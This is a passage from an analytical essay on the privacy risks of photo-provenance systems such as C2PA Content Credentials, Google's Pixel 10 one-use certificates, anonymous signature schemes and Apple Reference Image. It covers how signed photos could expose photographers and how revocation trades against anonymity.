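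The state whose crimes it records can then find it in four steps:

1. The organisation's public archive shows which tool it uses.
2. Services that index manifests let anyone search for other files with the same tool signature.
3. The anonymous footage enters a semi-public record when the organisation submits it to a monitoring body, and it has that signature too.
4. The state already knows which groups have staff in the area, and looks for one that uses the tool.

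Files from the conflict zone could identify their source even if none contains a name. Suppose 4,000 people and organisations use the tool worldwide, but only 20 work in that country and only two were in the district that month. The anonymity set is then two, and a match with the public archive could point to one of them.

Redaction would not help, because C2PA does not let anyone redact the certificate. The organisation could use a different tool in dangerous places, but using a tool that only endangered groups use would itself reveal that someone belongs to one. Just Security's contributors expect the number of potential users of documentation apps to stay small compared with other phone apps. An app built for human rights work may therefore collect less data than an ordinary camera app and still make its users easier to identify.

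A signing tool protects its users better when many people have it. If five million people in the country had phones that signed photos in the same way, the state would learn almost nothing from a match with the organisation's archive. This is a privacy argument for building signing into ordinary phones, provided that the phones do not give each owner a recognisable signature. If they do, the monitoring body could replace the original manifest with its own, as a newspaper can to protect a source.

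### The law that requires a name

In the third scenario, a law against disinformation ties a reporter's identity to her digital tools, so the government can trace her when she exposes official wrongdoing. WITNESS explains that a government could do this with C2PA by requiring journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. The standard would not need to change, because it already allows compulsory identity assertions, which some organisations have legitimate reasons to require. Software that checks the credential could not distinguish those organisations' use from the government's.

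C2PA foresaw this as well. In its list of harms, it cites existing laws that make journalists register their identity on social media, and warns that governments use these laws to suppress dissent. C2PA usually replies that signing is opt-in, but that does little to protect a reporter whose government requires her to sign.

The harm here comes from the law, since a government that can compel journalists to register could also make them print their names under every photo, without cryptography. But credentials would make such a law easier to enforce, because a social network could automatically block every upload without a registered name, and a forger could not easily use somebody else's name. A reporter who refused to register could still publish unsigned footage abroad, but viewers used to credentials might doubt it.

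WITNESS thinks the more likely danger in the near term is that a well-meaning regulator could require C2PA credentials to label AI content without realising how much other information they can hold. Whether the labelling laws now in force require these credentials depends on their wording, which differs between countries.

Phillips also mentions a scenario in which a government denies someone a role verifying online content because it does not consider that person ideologically aligned. Even a perfectly anonymous camera would not prevent this, because the government controls who may vouch for the footage.

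### How a body of work identifies its maker

WITNESS warns that someone could work out identities by comparing many files. A photographer who checks each file separately before publishing it may miss this risk. A state could collect an activist's manifests from a public store and use the times, places and device details to map the activist's movements over months.

Suppose an anonymous photographer publishes signed pictures of three events in a city of one million people, and the records show that one person took them all. If 1% of the city attended each event, and attendance at one was unrelated to attendance at the others, the expected number of people at all three would be

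1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

People who go to one protest are more likely to go to another, so the true number would be larger, but it would still shrink with each new picture.

An investigator may need only a little phone location data to identify people and trace their movements. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) reports that Nicolas Baudoux, a journalist at the Belgian newspaper L'Echo, obtained free data from an American broker. The data covered only two weeks of 2025, but he could identify people in it and see where a colleague had been. Advertising data records a phone's location far more often than a photographer publishes pictures, so credentials would usually reveal fewer of a photographer's movements, but they would link those movements to the photographer's work.

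It is also uncertain whether new certificates would prevent images from being linked. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, compared Castellanos's research with the longer technical study behind *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by a team at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The Maryland team examined pictures that each had their own certificate and found that the manifests still contained enough consistent detail, such as the versions of editing tools and the order of edits, to link separate images to the same device. For example, someone who always crops, then brightens, then sharpens in an old version of one app leaves the same pattern even when the key is new.

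Searches by place can also expose people. C2PA's list of harms includes searches for all content from a chosen area. C2PA considers this a significant concern because helping the media search for content is one of the standard's intended uses. The same kind of search that a picture editor could use to find witnesses to a fire could help the police find everyone who published a signed photo from the square outside parliament.

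McCollum also found evidence against part of WITNESS's argument, the worry that profiles will grow over many years. The Maryland team showed that some signed files stop passing the check within a year even if nobody changes them. McCollum concludes that this limits how far back anyone could build a reliable automated profile.

That protection seems weak. The times and places in the manifest remain readable after the signature stops verifying, and an intelligence officer looking for suspects does not need proof that would satisfy a court. Someone wrongly accused could at least point out that the record no longer verifies. For the human rights defender, expiry may be the worse outcome, because international trials often begin years after the crime. Her footage could lose some of its value as evidence while the manifest still helped the state to find her. A trusted time-stamp can extend the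 signature's validity, but it also keeps the profile reliable for longer.

### What a check reveals about the viewer

Credentials can expose people who view footage as well as those who make or submit it. If the software that checks a credential contacts a server, the server's operator may learn the viewer's IP address and approximate location, which file they checked, and when. Signing can leave similar records when the camera or editing software requests a time-stamp, checks whether a certificate is still valid, or stores a manifest online.

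The Maryland team found such leaks in working services. Websites where people upload a file for checking received the whole file, all its provenance data, the user's IP address and the exact time. Even a checker that runs on the user's own computer sent background requests to a server once a minute while the session was open.

If an editor spent 40 minutes examining a leaked video before deciding whether to publish it, the server would receive about 40 requests. Even if the requests contained no part of the video, the server's operator could see that someone at the newspaper was checking credentials, and for how long. If the editor had used an upload site, the operator would also have the unpublished video. A government that obtained the operator's logs might learn about an investigation before the newspaper had contacted anyone for comment.

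C2PA has considered the related risk that, when a manifest refers to an assertion stored online, whoever runs that storage could track people who open it, much as advertisers track people who open an email. Its specifications therefore favour assertions stored inside the file, so that ordinary playback does not have to fetch anything. According to WITNESS, however, the specifications contain no consent mechanism, opt-out or disclosure requirement for the requests that checking software does make.

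One answer is to run the whole check on the viewer's device. *Origin Lens* (Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that does this for Content Credentials. The app reads the manifest, checks the certificate against a list of trusted authorities, and recomputes the picture's hash, which took less than half a second for a 12-megapixel image on an iPhone 15 Pro. It can also search the ordinary metadata for traces of an image generator. Neither check needs a network connection, so there is no remote log to protect.

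If Origin Lens finds no manifest, it automatically sends the picture to an outside service to check for an AI watermark. Castellanos and Santos (2026) note in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that most content still carries no provenance, so the app would send out most pictures a viewer might check. Loth and colleagues made reverse image search optional because it leaves traces with outside companies. The same reasoning applies to the watermark check, and an editor with a leaked photo would be safer if the app asked before sending it.

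The gap also complicates the hypothesis that marking AI output puts the burden on AI companies. Here the viewer gives up some privacy to check for an AI mark, and the picture may be a genuine photograph by someone who has never used AI.

Checking on the device has another drawback, because a phone that never contacts a server cannot detect that an authority has withdrawn a certificate. The phone could download the full list of withdrawn certificates every day, which would reveal that somebody uses the app but not which pictures they check. To keep that privacy, the viewer would accept finding out about a withdrawal up to a day late.

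### Photo metadata, printer dots and a leaked report

The WITNESS scenarios are invented, and McCollum describes measured leaks but names no one harmed through a Content Credential. Older kinds of embedded data have exposed real people, and those cases help show which of the feared steps happen in practice.

In December 2012, John McAfee, the founder of a well-known antivirus company, was hiding from the Belizean police, who wanted to question him about the killing of a neighbour. Journalists from Vice were travelling with him, and the magazine published an iPhone photo of him. The file still contained GPS coordinates, which readers soon used to work out that he was in Guatemala. The Guatemalan authorities detained him a few days later for entering the country illegally. By then he had also appeared publicly and sought asylum, so the photo was not the only thing that led to his detention.

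This resembles the filmmaker's case, since the journalists published information they had not noticed. But McAfee at first claimed he had faked the coordinates, which was possible because anyone can edit ordinary metadata. If the phone had signed them, that claim would have been much harder to believe. Signing protects honest witnesses from false accusations of forgery, but it also keeps fugitives and dissidents from credibly denying a true record.

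Many colour laser printers add a faint pattern of yellow dots to every page, a form of identification that users did not choose. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the pattern from one series of Xerox printers and found that it gave the date, the time and the printer's serial number. The usual explanation is that manufacturers added the dots to help governments catch counterfeiters. But the dots also appear on political leaflets, and most people who print something don't know they are there.

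People often say that these dots exposed Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. In 2017 she printed a secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to The Intercept, a news website. The Intercept published a scan in which the dots were still visible. Robert Graham, a security researcher, decoded them to get a date and time in May 2017 and a printer serial number.

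The FBI gave a different account in the affidavit supporting her arrest. The Intercept had shown the government a copy of the report to verify it. Officials noticed creases, which suggested somebody had printed the pages and carried them out of a secure building. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and a search of their work computers found that Winner had exchanged emails with The Intercept. The affidavit does not mention the dots. Investigators may have read the dots as well, but the evidence they described was enough without them. Winner pleaded guilty, and in 2018 a court sentenced her to 63 months in prison.

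The agency's print log narrowed the possible sources to six people, and the emails narrowed them to one. The Intercept could have removed every dot from the scan without affecting either step. For signed photos, the equivalent of the print log would be the records kept by a company that issues certificates or time-stamps. A newspaper can strip the manifest before publication but cannot delete those records, so a source's safety may also depend on what the company kept when her phone first requested a signature.

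## Google's Pixel 10 and signatures that cannot be linked

An ordinary certificate contains the phone's public key, a serial number, the certificate's start and expiry dates, and the issuing authority's signature. The marcher's cat picture could identify her because it carried the same certificate as her photo of the police. Anyone with a large collection of pictures can make such matches in bulk by grouping the pictures by serial number, with one group for each phone.

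The picture with her name on it can also come later. If she posts the photo of the police line anonymously this year and posts a signed wedding photo under her name in three years, the wedding photo will reveal that she took the earlier one. To stay anonymous, she would have to keep her name off every picture from that phone for as long as anyone had a copy of the anonymous one.

### How a Pixel 10 gets its certificates

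In September 2025, Lynch and Hanna described how Google designed the Pixel 10 to keep the signatures on its photos from being linked to one another. The phone's camera app adds a Content Credential to every JPEG photo, whether or not AI was used. Google's reason is that people who see labels only on AI pictures tend to assume that all other pictures are real.

The phone's security chip, the Titan M2, generates and stores the key pair used for signing. The chip is certified as strongly resistant to attempts to extract or tamper with its keys.

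To get a certificate for the new key, the phone must then send Google's certificate authority an attestation, which is a signed statement from the phone's hardware about the state of the phone. The authority uses it to check that the request comes from a genuine phone running a certified version of Android, and to see how recently the phone received security updates. It also checks which app asked for the key and whether the security chip made the key. These checks don't require the owner's name, whereas the more common approach of making people log in would give the authority a record of which account received which certificate.

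Once the authority has issued the certificate, the phone uses the key to sign only one image. The next photo gets a new key and certificate. If the marcher takes 300 photos in a year, a viewer who collects them all finds 300 unrelated public keys.

The phone also makes its own time-stamps, which most devices have to request from an outside server. A Pixel 10 keeps a clock in a protected area where the user cannot adjust it, synchronises it while online, and signs the time when the owner takes a photo. Google gives the example of photographing a remote waterfall, but the feature would be at least as useful at a march where the government has cut off mobile service. It also means that no outside company receives a request from the phone when the marcher takes a picture.

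The phone's clock keeps running without a connection only while the phone is on, so someone who turns her phone off on the way to a protest may lose offline time-stamping until she reconnects. The time-stamps also need a signature, and if a phone signed them all with one recognisable key, viewers could link its photos through the time-stamps instead.

### What viewers cannot learn and what Google could

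Lynch and Hanna write that one-use keys make it "cryptographically impossible" to link two images. This is fair for the keys, since a viewer can't tell from two independent public keys whether they came from the same phone, but it is too strong a claim about the photos themselves. The credential still shows that a Pixel took the picture, which narrows down who could have taken it. McCollum reported that consistent editing habits can link pictures that have different certificates. Forensic analysts can also sometimes match photos by the faint noise pattern of a camera's sensor, which changing certificates does not remove.

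Google issues the certificates, so it may be able to link images that a viewer cannot. Lynch and Hanna say that owners need not fear that "another person or Google" could use the credentials to link their images. But Paquin, writing about the same design, notes that an issuer can still recognise and trace each certificate.

Suppose Google saved one line for every certificate request, with the public key, the time and the IP address. The police bring Google an anonymous photo, which contains the public key. Google finds the matching line and gives them the IP address, and the phone company tells them which customer was using it. If the phone had collected 30 certificates in one session, the log could also show that 30 photos came from the same phone.

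Google says it keeps no such log. Lynch and Hanna write that its certificate authorities follow a strict no-logging policy for information, such as IP addresses, that could tie a certificate to a user. This protects users because a court cannot obtain records that never existed. However, nobody can tell from a photo whether Google follows the policy, and a government could order the company to start logging without any visible change to the phone. So although cryptography stops viewers from comparing the marcher's keys, she still has to trust Google not to keep the records.

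### Four ways to hide the signer

Paquin's March 2026 post compares the Pixel's approach with three others. In the simplest, the signer makes her own certificate, with no outside authority. This suits an artist like Banksy, who wants people to recognise a body of work without learning who made it. The artist could publish the certificate on a website, and viewers could then confirm that the site's owner signed each picture. But all the pictures are linked, the certificate proves only that the artist has a key, and C2PA's trust list would not cover it.

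One-use certificates, like the Pixel's, stop viewers from linking signatures to each other, but the issuer can still link them. The signer needs a different kind of cryptography to prevent that too.

One candidate is BBS, a signature scheme named after the cryptographers Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham. An issuer signs a list of facts about a person, such as her name, employer and role. Her software can then prove that the issuer signed a list containing a particular employer, while hiding the other entries and the signature itself. An ordinary signature could be checked only if she revealed the whole list. The software uses fresh random numbers for each proof, so even the issuer cannot tell whether two proofs came from the same person. It also ties each proof to the hash of one picture, so nobody can move the proof to another. The Internet Engineering Task Force is working on a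 standard for BBS, but C2PA would have to change its specification to accept such signatures.

The other candidate is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the photographer's camera signs in the usual way with an ordinary certificate. Her software later replaces the signature and certificate with a proof of this statement:

*There is a certificate C, containing a public key K, and a signature S, such that*

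1. *a trusted authority signed C;*
2. *S is a valid signature on this picture's manifest under K;*
3. *C was valid when the software made this proof.*

The viewer learns that all three parts are true but does not learn C, K or S. The proof can name the authority or show only that it belongs to a trusted group. Withholding the name matters if the authority serves a single small organisation, because the name would identify that organisation.

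| Strategy | Can viewers link two pictures? | Can the issuer recognise the signer's certificate? | Does it fit the current standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed certificate | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| One-use certificates | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof over an ordinary certificate | No | No | Partly: the original signature fits, but the anonymised version does not |

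Paquin finds the zero-knowledge approach very promising because camera makers and certificate authorities could keep their present systems. But the anonymised manifest uses a non-standard signature algorithm and a custom assertion, and current checking software cannot process either. If the marcher published such a picture today, most viewers could not confirm the proof.

Paquin has built prototypes of both, although the BBS version uses a toy credential. *C2PA Signer Privacy*, an earlier draft on the same site, says that early tests suggested the zero-knowledge method would be practical, but that more experiments are needed.

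### An agency photographer with no name

Suppose the news agency in Paquin's scenario has 400 photographers, and one of them photographs soldiers firing on civilians. She wants to prove that she belongs to the agency without letting anyone, including the agency, identify her.

A self-signed certificate would not help the photographer, because it cannot show that she works for the agency. If the agency vouched for her key on its website, it would know which pictures were hers. The agency could instead run its own certificate authority and give each photographer a supply of single-use certificates. Readers would see that the agency had certified the signer, but they could not link her pictures to one another. The agency would still have a record of who received each certificate, though, and a court could ask for it. *C2PA Signer Privacy* adds that this would be hard to run in practice, because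 it complicates key handling on every photographer's device.

With BBS, the agency would give each photographer one credential listing her name, employer, role and office. To sign the picture of the soldiers, she would reveal only the employer. The proof could have come from any of the 400 photographers, and even the agency could not use it to narrow them down. If she also revealed an office where eight photographers worked, her anonymity set would fall from 400 to eight.

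Under the present standard, she could put a privacy-preserving credential in an identity assertion, but the camera or app would still have to sign the manifest with an ordinary X.509 certificate. *C2PA Signer Privacy* warns that this signature could undo the credential's anonymity, because the authority that issued the certificate can recognise the signature. She would need to hide it too, perhaps with a zero-knowledge proof.

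Privacy also depends on who removes the original signature. In another of Paquin's scenarios, a newspaper receives a signed video from a confidential source and wants to publish it without revealing the source's device. The newspaper could make the zero-knowledge proof itself, which would hide the signature from readers, but the newsroom would still have the original file. To stay anonymous to her employer, the agency photographer has to make the proof before sending the picture, and send it through a channel that does not identify her.

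Even then, the agency knows where it sends people. If it had sent only three of its 400 photographers to that city, its travel records would narrow the possible sources to those three, just as a print log narrowed the suspects in the Reality Winner case to six. An agency that doesn't want to know who took a picture has to consider its travel records as well as its certificates.

### Shutting out a phone that cheats

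Anonymity makes it harder to deal with forgers. When a phone with one ordinary certificate signs a fake, the authority can add the certificate's serial number to a public list of revoked certificates. Software that checks the list will then reject the phone's other pictures too, because they all carry the same serial number. That shared number also exposes honest photographers by linking their pictures to one another.

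To revoke a phone's one-use certificates, the issuer would need to know every certificate it had given that phone. A zero-knowledge proof hides the certificate's serial number, so viewers cannot look it up to check whether it has been revoked. Paquin's version proves that the certificate was valid when the software anonymised the picture, but this does not help if the authority discovers the fraud later.

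In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) showed in August 2026 that an attacker could get Pixel phones to sign images they had not captured. He published a YouTube video with a false "Captured with a camera" label, and reported the same day that Google appeared to have removed the label, presumably by hand. Google had warned in its 2025 description of the design that the design's security depended on keeping the app and the operating system up to date.

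Removing the label from one forgery does not affect anything else the same phone has signed. To find those other files, Google would need a record connecting the phone's certificates, but its privacy promise depends on having no such record that can be traced to a user.

The least intrusive way to cut off a forger is to stop giving the phone new certificates. A phone that uses one for every photo must keep requesting more, and the authority can check its attestation each time. If a phone could store only 50 certificates, a forger could sign at most 50 more pictures after being cut off. But an honest photographer who spent a week offline might also run out. The method also fails if the attestation still looks normal, as it may after a successful attack.

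Somebody could keep a sealed record of which phone received each certificate and open it only after proven abuse. Some anonymous signature schemes build this in by giving a manager a key that can unmask any signer. This works well against forgers, but a court could order the manager to unmask an honest photographer, and a thief could steal the key. If the key were split between organisations in two countries, a government would need help from both to unmask anyone.

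A third answer keeps everyone anonymous. The authority publishes a list of known forgeries, and with every new picture, each phone includes proof that its hidden key did not sign any of them. Intel has used a scheme of this type, called Enhanced Privacy ID, to let its processors prove that they are genuine. Each new photo needs a separate proof for each listed forgery, so a list of 1,000 forgeries would require 1,000 proofs per photo. The phone also needs an up-to-date list, and pictures that the forger signed before the authority listed the forgery would still pass.

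Those older pictures are the hardest part, because withdrawing everything a phone has ever signed requires someone to know which pictures it signed. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that Apple puts the same signature on all its certified images, yet can revoke every image from a suspect sensor. Viewers therefore can't use the signature to link pictures, but Apple needs some way to connect an image with its sensor.

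Revocation can also help the public link anonymous photos to each other. If 40 of them stop passing the check within the same hour, an observer can guess that one phone took them all. A government might exploit this by reporting an activist's phone as a source of forgeries and watching which pictures fail. The authority could hide the connection by revoking certificates from many phones together once a week, but known forgeries would then stay trusted for up to seven days.

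For phones sold to the public, refusing new certificates seems the best of these compromises, because it requires no list of who signed what. It would leave some forgeries in circulation, and a court examining an old picture might reasonably want more assurance. Proofs against a list of forgeries suit a group like the agency's 400 photographers better, because the list should stay short.

### Certifying a picture with no signer

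These difficulties arise because somebody has to sign. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that avoids them by certifying real images from their content alone. The method works because an image generator can usually reproduce its own pictures more faithfully than it can reproduce real photographs.

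The software works backwards from a picture through a generator to find an input that might have produced it. It then runs the generator on that input and compares the result with the original by pixels, structure, content, and how similar the two look to a person. It combines these comparisons into a score between 0 and 1, with lower scores for closer copies.

For each generator, the researchers set a threshold using AI-generated pictures, so that at most 1% of that generator's output would reach it. If *a*(*x*, *G*) is the score of picture *x* under generator *G*, and *t*(*G*) is that generator's threshold, the software certifies the picture only if

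*a*(*x*, *G*) ≥ *t*(*G*) for every generator *G* it tests.

If any generator makes a close enough copy, the software leaves the picture uncertified and provides the copy as evidence. Somebody with that generator could have made the picture, so even if it is real, a person accused on the basis of the picture could plausibly deny that it is.

Ordinary detectors, by contrast, label every picture real or fake. Hashmi and colleagues tested 20 of them and found that the best accuracy fell from 99.5% on images from 2022 generators to 76% on images from 2026 generators. One detector labeled 93.25% of a test set correctly at its usual setting, but it could certify almost no real images when the researchers let it pass only 1% of AI images as real. Tiny deliberate changes to the pixels reduced the accuracy of all 20 detectors to below 2%.

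The new method was more resistant to the same kind of attack. For the generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, raising the threshold from 0.0365 to 0.038 was enough to keep the error rate at 1%. In another test, the researchers simulated an attack by generating 100 pictures from one prompt, choosing the most promising and altering its pixels. Scoring the 100 candidates took about 19.5 minutes, and the final picture scored only 0.0154.

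That test used a single prompt, and Hashmi and colleagues say it does not show robustness against larger searches or different methods. They also exclude attackers who retrain a generator. The 1% limit applies only to the generators tested, and the software needs full access to a generator to run it backwards. A fake from a private commercial model could therefore pass more often.

The method also certifies very few images now. The researchers collected 3,000 images from Reddit and found that a 2022 generator failed to reproduce 1,116 of them, or 37.2%. Generators from 2024 failed on 55 to 79, or at most 2.6%.

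With so few real pictures passing, a 1% error rate matters more than it seems to. Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 pictures, half of them AI-generated, and the software certifies 2.6% of the real ones and 1% of the AI ones:

5,000 × 0.026 = 130 real pictures certified

5,000 × 0.01 = 50 AI pictures certified

50 ÷ (130 + 50) ≈ 28%

More than a quarter of the certified pictures would be fake, or about 4% if only one picture in ten were AI-generated. The 1% is an upper limit, so the true shares could be lower, but an editor would need to know roughly how many incoming pictures were fake before relying on a certificate. Each check also takes 11.67 seconds per generator on the graphics card the researchers used, or about a minute for five generators, which is acceptable for a front-page picture but too slow for everything posted on a social network.

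The test would appeal to the marcher because it uses no key, issuer or device record that could lead back to her. A newspaper could run it on its own computers. Each certificate lists the generators tested and the calibration date, so the newspaper can repeat the test when a better generator appears and withdraw the certificate if the picture no longer passes. Withdrawing it does not reveal who took the picture or what else she photographed.

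She would give up the signed capture time and the record of edits, and her chances of getting a certificate would depend partly on her subject. Hashmi and colleagues found that pictures with fine details and overlapping objects are generally harder to reproduce, although a generator copied one complicated scene well. A photo of a dense crowd facing a police line would probably have a better chance than a close-up of one protester's bruised arm.

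## Apple Reference Image

A camera maker can also keep a photographer's key out of a picture by signing it for her. Apple introduced such a feature, Apple Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026 (Apple, 2026). The phone signs the photo first. Apple's servers then check that signature and put Apple's own on the finished picture, so reference images from every phone have the same signer. The owner can still edit her ordinary photo, and the reference image beside it shows what the sensor recorded.

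The feature is opt-in and covers only the main camera. The marcher would turn it on in the phone's settings and then choose Reference mode in the Camera app (Rechsteiner, 2026, *«Apple Reference Image»*).

### Cameras that invent detail

Apple signs the sensor's raw data because the photo a phone normally shows has been through a lot of processing, some of it now by generative AI. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a licence plate too distant for the lens to resolve, on which AI zoom turned an R and an M into an A and an N, and made an 8 look like a B. In other examples, AI changed the direction of a person's gaze and the shape of their teeth, and brightening a dark scene made a QR code unreadable.

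Most invented detail is harmless, such as crisper edges. But suppose the marcher zooms in on an officer's shoulder number and her phone's processing fills in a wrong digit. If the phone signs the processed photo, it will certify the wrong number, and an innocent officer might be accused even though nobody forged anything. In the raw data, the number would be too blurred to read.

Apple keeps the sensor's data. Masud and colleagues, who worked at the University of Toronto and Samsung, instead propose that the phone train a small neural network as it takes the picture. The network learns to turn the enhanced version back into the earlier one, and the phone stores the network with the photo in 180 KB. They scored the results in decibels, where higher means closer to the original. On enlarged text the method scored 31.26, against 27.22 for a network with no information saved at capture. On dark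 scenes it scored 36.34 against 23.04. The recovered picture is still an estimate, and the researchers leave open how to protect the stored network from tampering.

### From the sensor to the finished picture

According to Gregory, each sensor creates its own key pair when it first starts up on the factory line, and the private key never leaves the sensor. Apple certifies the public key and keeps a factory record of which sensor and which security chip went into the same phone.

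When the marcher selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state in which its own firmware cannot change the pixels. The sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, before the operating system receives them. Malicious software on the phone could delete the photo, but it could not alter the pixels without invalidating the signature. The security chip signs the few values that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom.

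The phone uses signed time tokens from Apple, rather than its own clock, to prove when a photo was taken. It fetches a token every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs this token together with the pixels, which proves that the photo is no older than the token. After the capture, the phone requests another token to establish the latest time the photo could have been taken. If the marcher's phone fetched a token at 15:00 and she took her photo at 15:07, a second token at 15:08 would show that she took it between 15:00 and 15:08.

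If the government cut off mobile service at 14:00 and she reconnected at 22:00, the window would be eight hours. That would prove which day she took the photo, but not whether she took it before or after the police ordered people to disperse. If Apple cannot verify the earlier token, it uses 31 March 2026 as the start of the window, because the feature did not exist before then.

These requests reach Apple through a relay, which receives the phone's IP address but does not pass it on. Apple can read the requests, but the relay cannot. A Pixel 10 avoids this exchange by signing the time on the device.

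The phone saves the pixels, the other values and the tokens in a file that Apple calls a secure digital negative. The file can stay on the phone indefinitely. To develop it, the owner taps a badge on the photo. The phone then uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple built for private AI processing.

There, software checks the signatures and uses the factory record to confirm that the sensor and the security chip belong together. A neural network scores whether the data have the physical characteristics of real sensor output. The software then turns the data into a viewable picture by estimating the full colour of each point (each sensor pixel records only one colour), adjusting the brightness for a screen and compressing the result. Apple's signing service signs the picture with two algorithms, one of which should withstand quantum computers. The phone moves the negative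 to its deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it.

In the blog post *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*, software developer Tsai (2026) questions why any of this has to leave the phone. Apple (2026) explains in its technical paper that an attacker who controls a phone could corrupt the processing there, but not on the servers. The privacy goal is another reason, because somebody has to check the phone's signature, remove it and vouch for what remains. Paquin would do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which does not require a trusted company, whereas Apple uses a server, which has the advantage that it already works.

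### What an outside observer cannot tell

Apple claims that "an outside observer cannot determine" whether any two reference images came from the same device, and that neither Apple nor anyone else can see what the pictures show.

The first part of the claim holds because the finished picture contains Apple's signature, not the sensor's. If the marcher published her photos of her cat and the police line as reference images, a viewer would find no shared device certificate. Schneier (2026) writes in *Apple's Verified Photography System* that the system can also verify that several images came from one iPhone, but a reader pointed out that Apple promises the opposite in its paper.

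Like Google's claim for the Pixel, this one is safer as a statement about signatures than about pictures. Light processing may leave more of the sensor's noise pattern in place for analysts to match. The time tokens could be another clue. Suppose 180 people at the march use Reference mode, and their phones renew their tokens at unrelated moments over 15 minutes, or 900 seconds. If finished pictures gave the token's time to the second, the expected number of other phones sharing the marcher's token time would be

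179 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.2

Two pictures with the same token time would then probably come from one phone. If she had posted one under her name, the match could expose her as the photographer of the other. Rounding the times in the finished picture would largely remove this clue but also make the proof of time less precise.

The set of possible photographers may also be small. For now, only two phone models can take reference images, and the owner must first turn the feature on. The cheaper model starts at $1,199 in the United States.

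An undeveloped negative has none of this protection. A comment on Schneier's post quotes a warning from Apple's support page that sharing a Reference mode photo before development may reveal the phone's serial number. It may also reveal the whole frame, even if the photographer had zoomed in. Developing a photo takes a connection and a few moments, so a marcher who hurries to send hers to a newspaper before the police take her phone could also send the phone's serial number.

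### What Apple can tell

Apple has information about the photos that outside observers do not. According to the passage Schneier quotes from Apple's paper, the revocation service "must maintain a private record" of photo identifiers and the sensors they came from. The service never has access to the pictures, and the public cannot search the record. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), which describes a privacy notice in a test version of the software, reports that Apple receives sensor data, a hash and the results of the check.

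Google promises not to log the information that would tie certificates to a user, whereas Apple has to keep its record for revocation to work. If the police brought Apple an anonymous reference image, Apple could use that record to trace the picture to a sensor, and the factory record to trace the sensor to a phone. Sales or account records might then supply a name. MacTechNews' *Nachweislich echte Fotos* summarises Apple's promise as meaning that Apple cannot identify the photographer from the proof of authenticity. That may be true of the proof alone, but it is harder to believe when the proof is combined with Apple's records.

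The promise about the pictures' content has better support. Apple publishes the code that runs on the servers and records every production version in a tamper-evident log, so outside experts can look for ways the software might leak a photo. They have no similar way to check who has read the revocation record or which governments have asked for it.

### Withdrawing a picture without naming anyone

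Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor. If somebody gets a sensor to sign fakes, Apple looks up the sensor in its private record, finds the identifiers of the pictures it produced and revokes them. Apple can also refuse to certify anything more from that sensor. Each viewer's device checks pictures against a list stored on the device, so the check doesn't reveal to Apple which picture somebody is looking at.

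No step requires the photographer's name, and Apple says that revocation does not reveal which pictures came from the same sensor. As with one-use certificates, revocation would keep this hidden in practice only if Apple revoked pictures from several sensors together.

One of Schneier's commenters raises a more troubling possibility, that someone could have a journalist's phone declared compromised to discredit all her evidence. Apple's neural network might catch a phone that produces fakes, because Apple also tracks a sensor's results over a series of photos and can revoke them all if the results drift too far from what the sensor should physically produce. But the network could be wrong about a phone, or a government could lie about it. A photographer who had published anonymously would probably have to reveal that the phone was hers before she could object.

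### Apple's case against C2PA

Apple's paper criticises C2PA-based systems for attaching provenance after capture. By then, an attacker may have fed false pixels into the connection between the sensor and the rest of the phone, or taken over the operating system. Apple also argues that someone can compromise any later step in the chain of edits without viewers noticing, that a timestamp from the operating system is too weak, and that C2PA can tie a picture to the public identity of a person or device.

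The criticism of late signing is the strongest. A month before Apple's paper, Buchanan showed that Pixel phones could be made to sign images they had not captured, which is a failure of this general kind. The criticism about time is weaker for the Pixel 10, which keeps its clock in a protected area. The privacy criticism applies to a camera that signs everything with one certificate, but the standard does not require a name, and the Pixel uses each certificate only once, which already stops viewers from matching keys.

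C2PA can also list the edits in a manifest, whereas Apple's system leaves the viewer to compare two pictures and spot the differences. Another of Schneier's commenters thought Apple could have built the whole system on C2PA's open standard, which would have made it work with other companies' products.

### Gregory's praise and the objections

Gregory, who began building trusted camera tools with WITNESS 15 years ago, calls Apple's capture approach the most reliable yet for showing that a photo depicts reality. Apple briefed Gregory before the launch, but Gregory gives specific reasons for the praise: the system does not ask photographers to identify themselves, does not collect their location to verify a picture, and can respond when something goes wrong.

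Gregory also asks whether Apple's fraud check looks for photographs of screens, which Apple's paper does not specify. Specialist camera apps have checked for these for some time. Developers on Hacker News and Reddit also raised the problem of photographed screens, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Signing inside the sensor does not prevent this attack, and a check for realistic sensor data would not be enough by itself, because photographing a screen produces real sensor data. As other attacks become harder, photographing a screen may become the obvious choice for a forger.

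Apple does not disclose how its fraud model works, which Gregory considers defensible because disclosure would help forgers. But the secrecy also means outsiders cannot tell how often the model rejects genuine pictures, or whether it does so more often in some conditions, such as tear gas or darkness.

The developers' other main objection was that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The certificate depends on it too. If a government blocked the servers, or Apple stopped running them, the marcher would be left with a negative that may identify her phone and no way to turn it into a picture that does not. She could keep the negative until she left the country, but the police could find it if they searched her phone before then.

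### The face she removed

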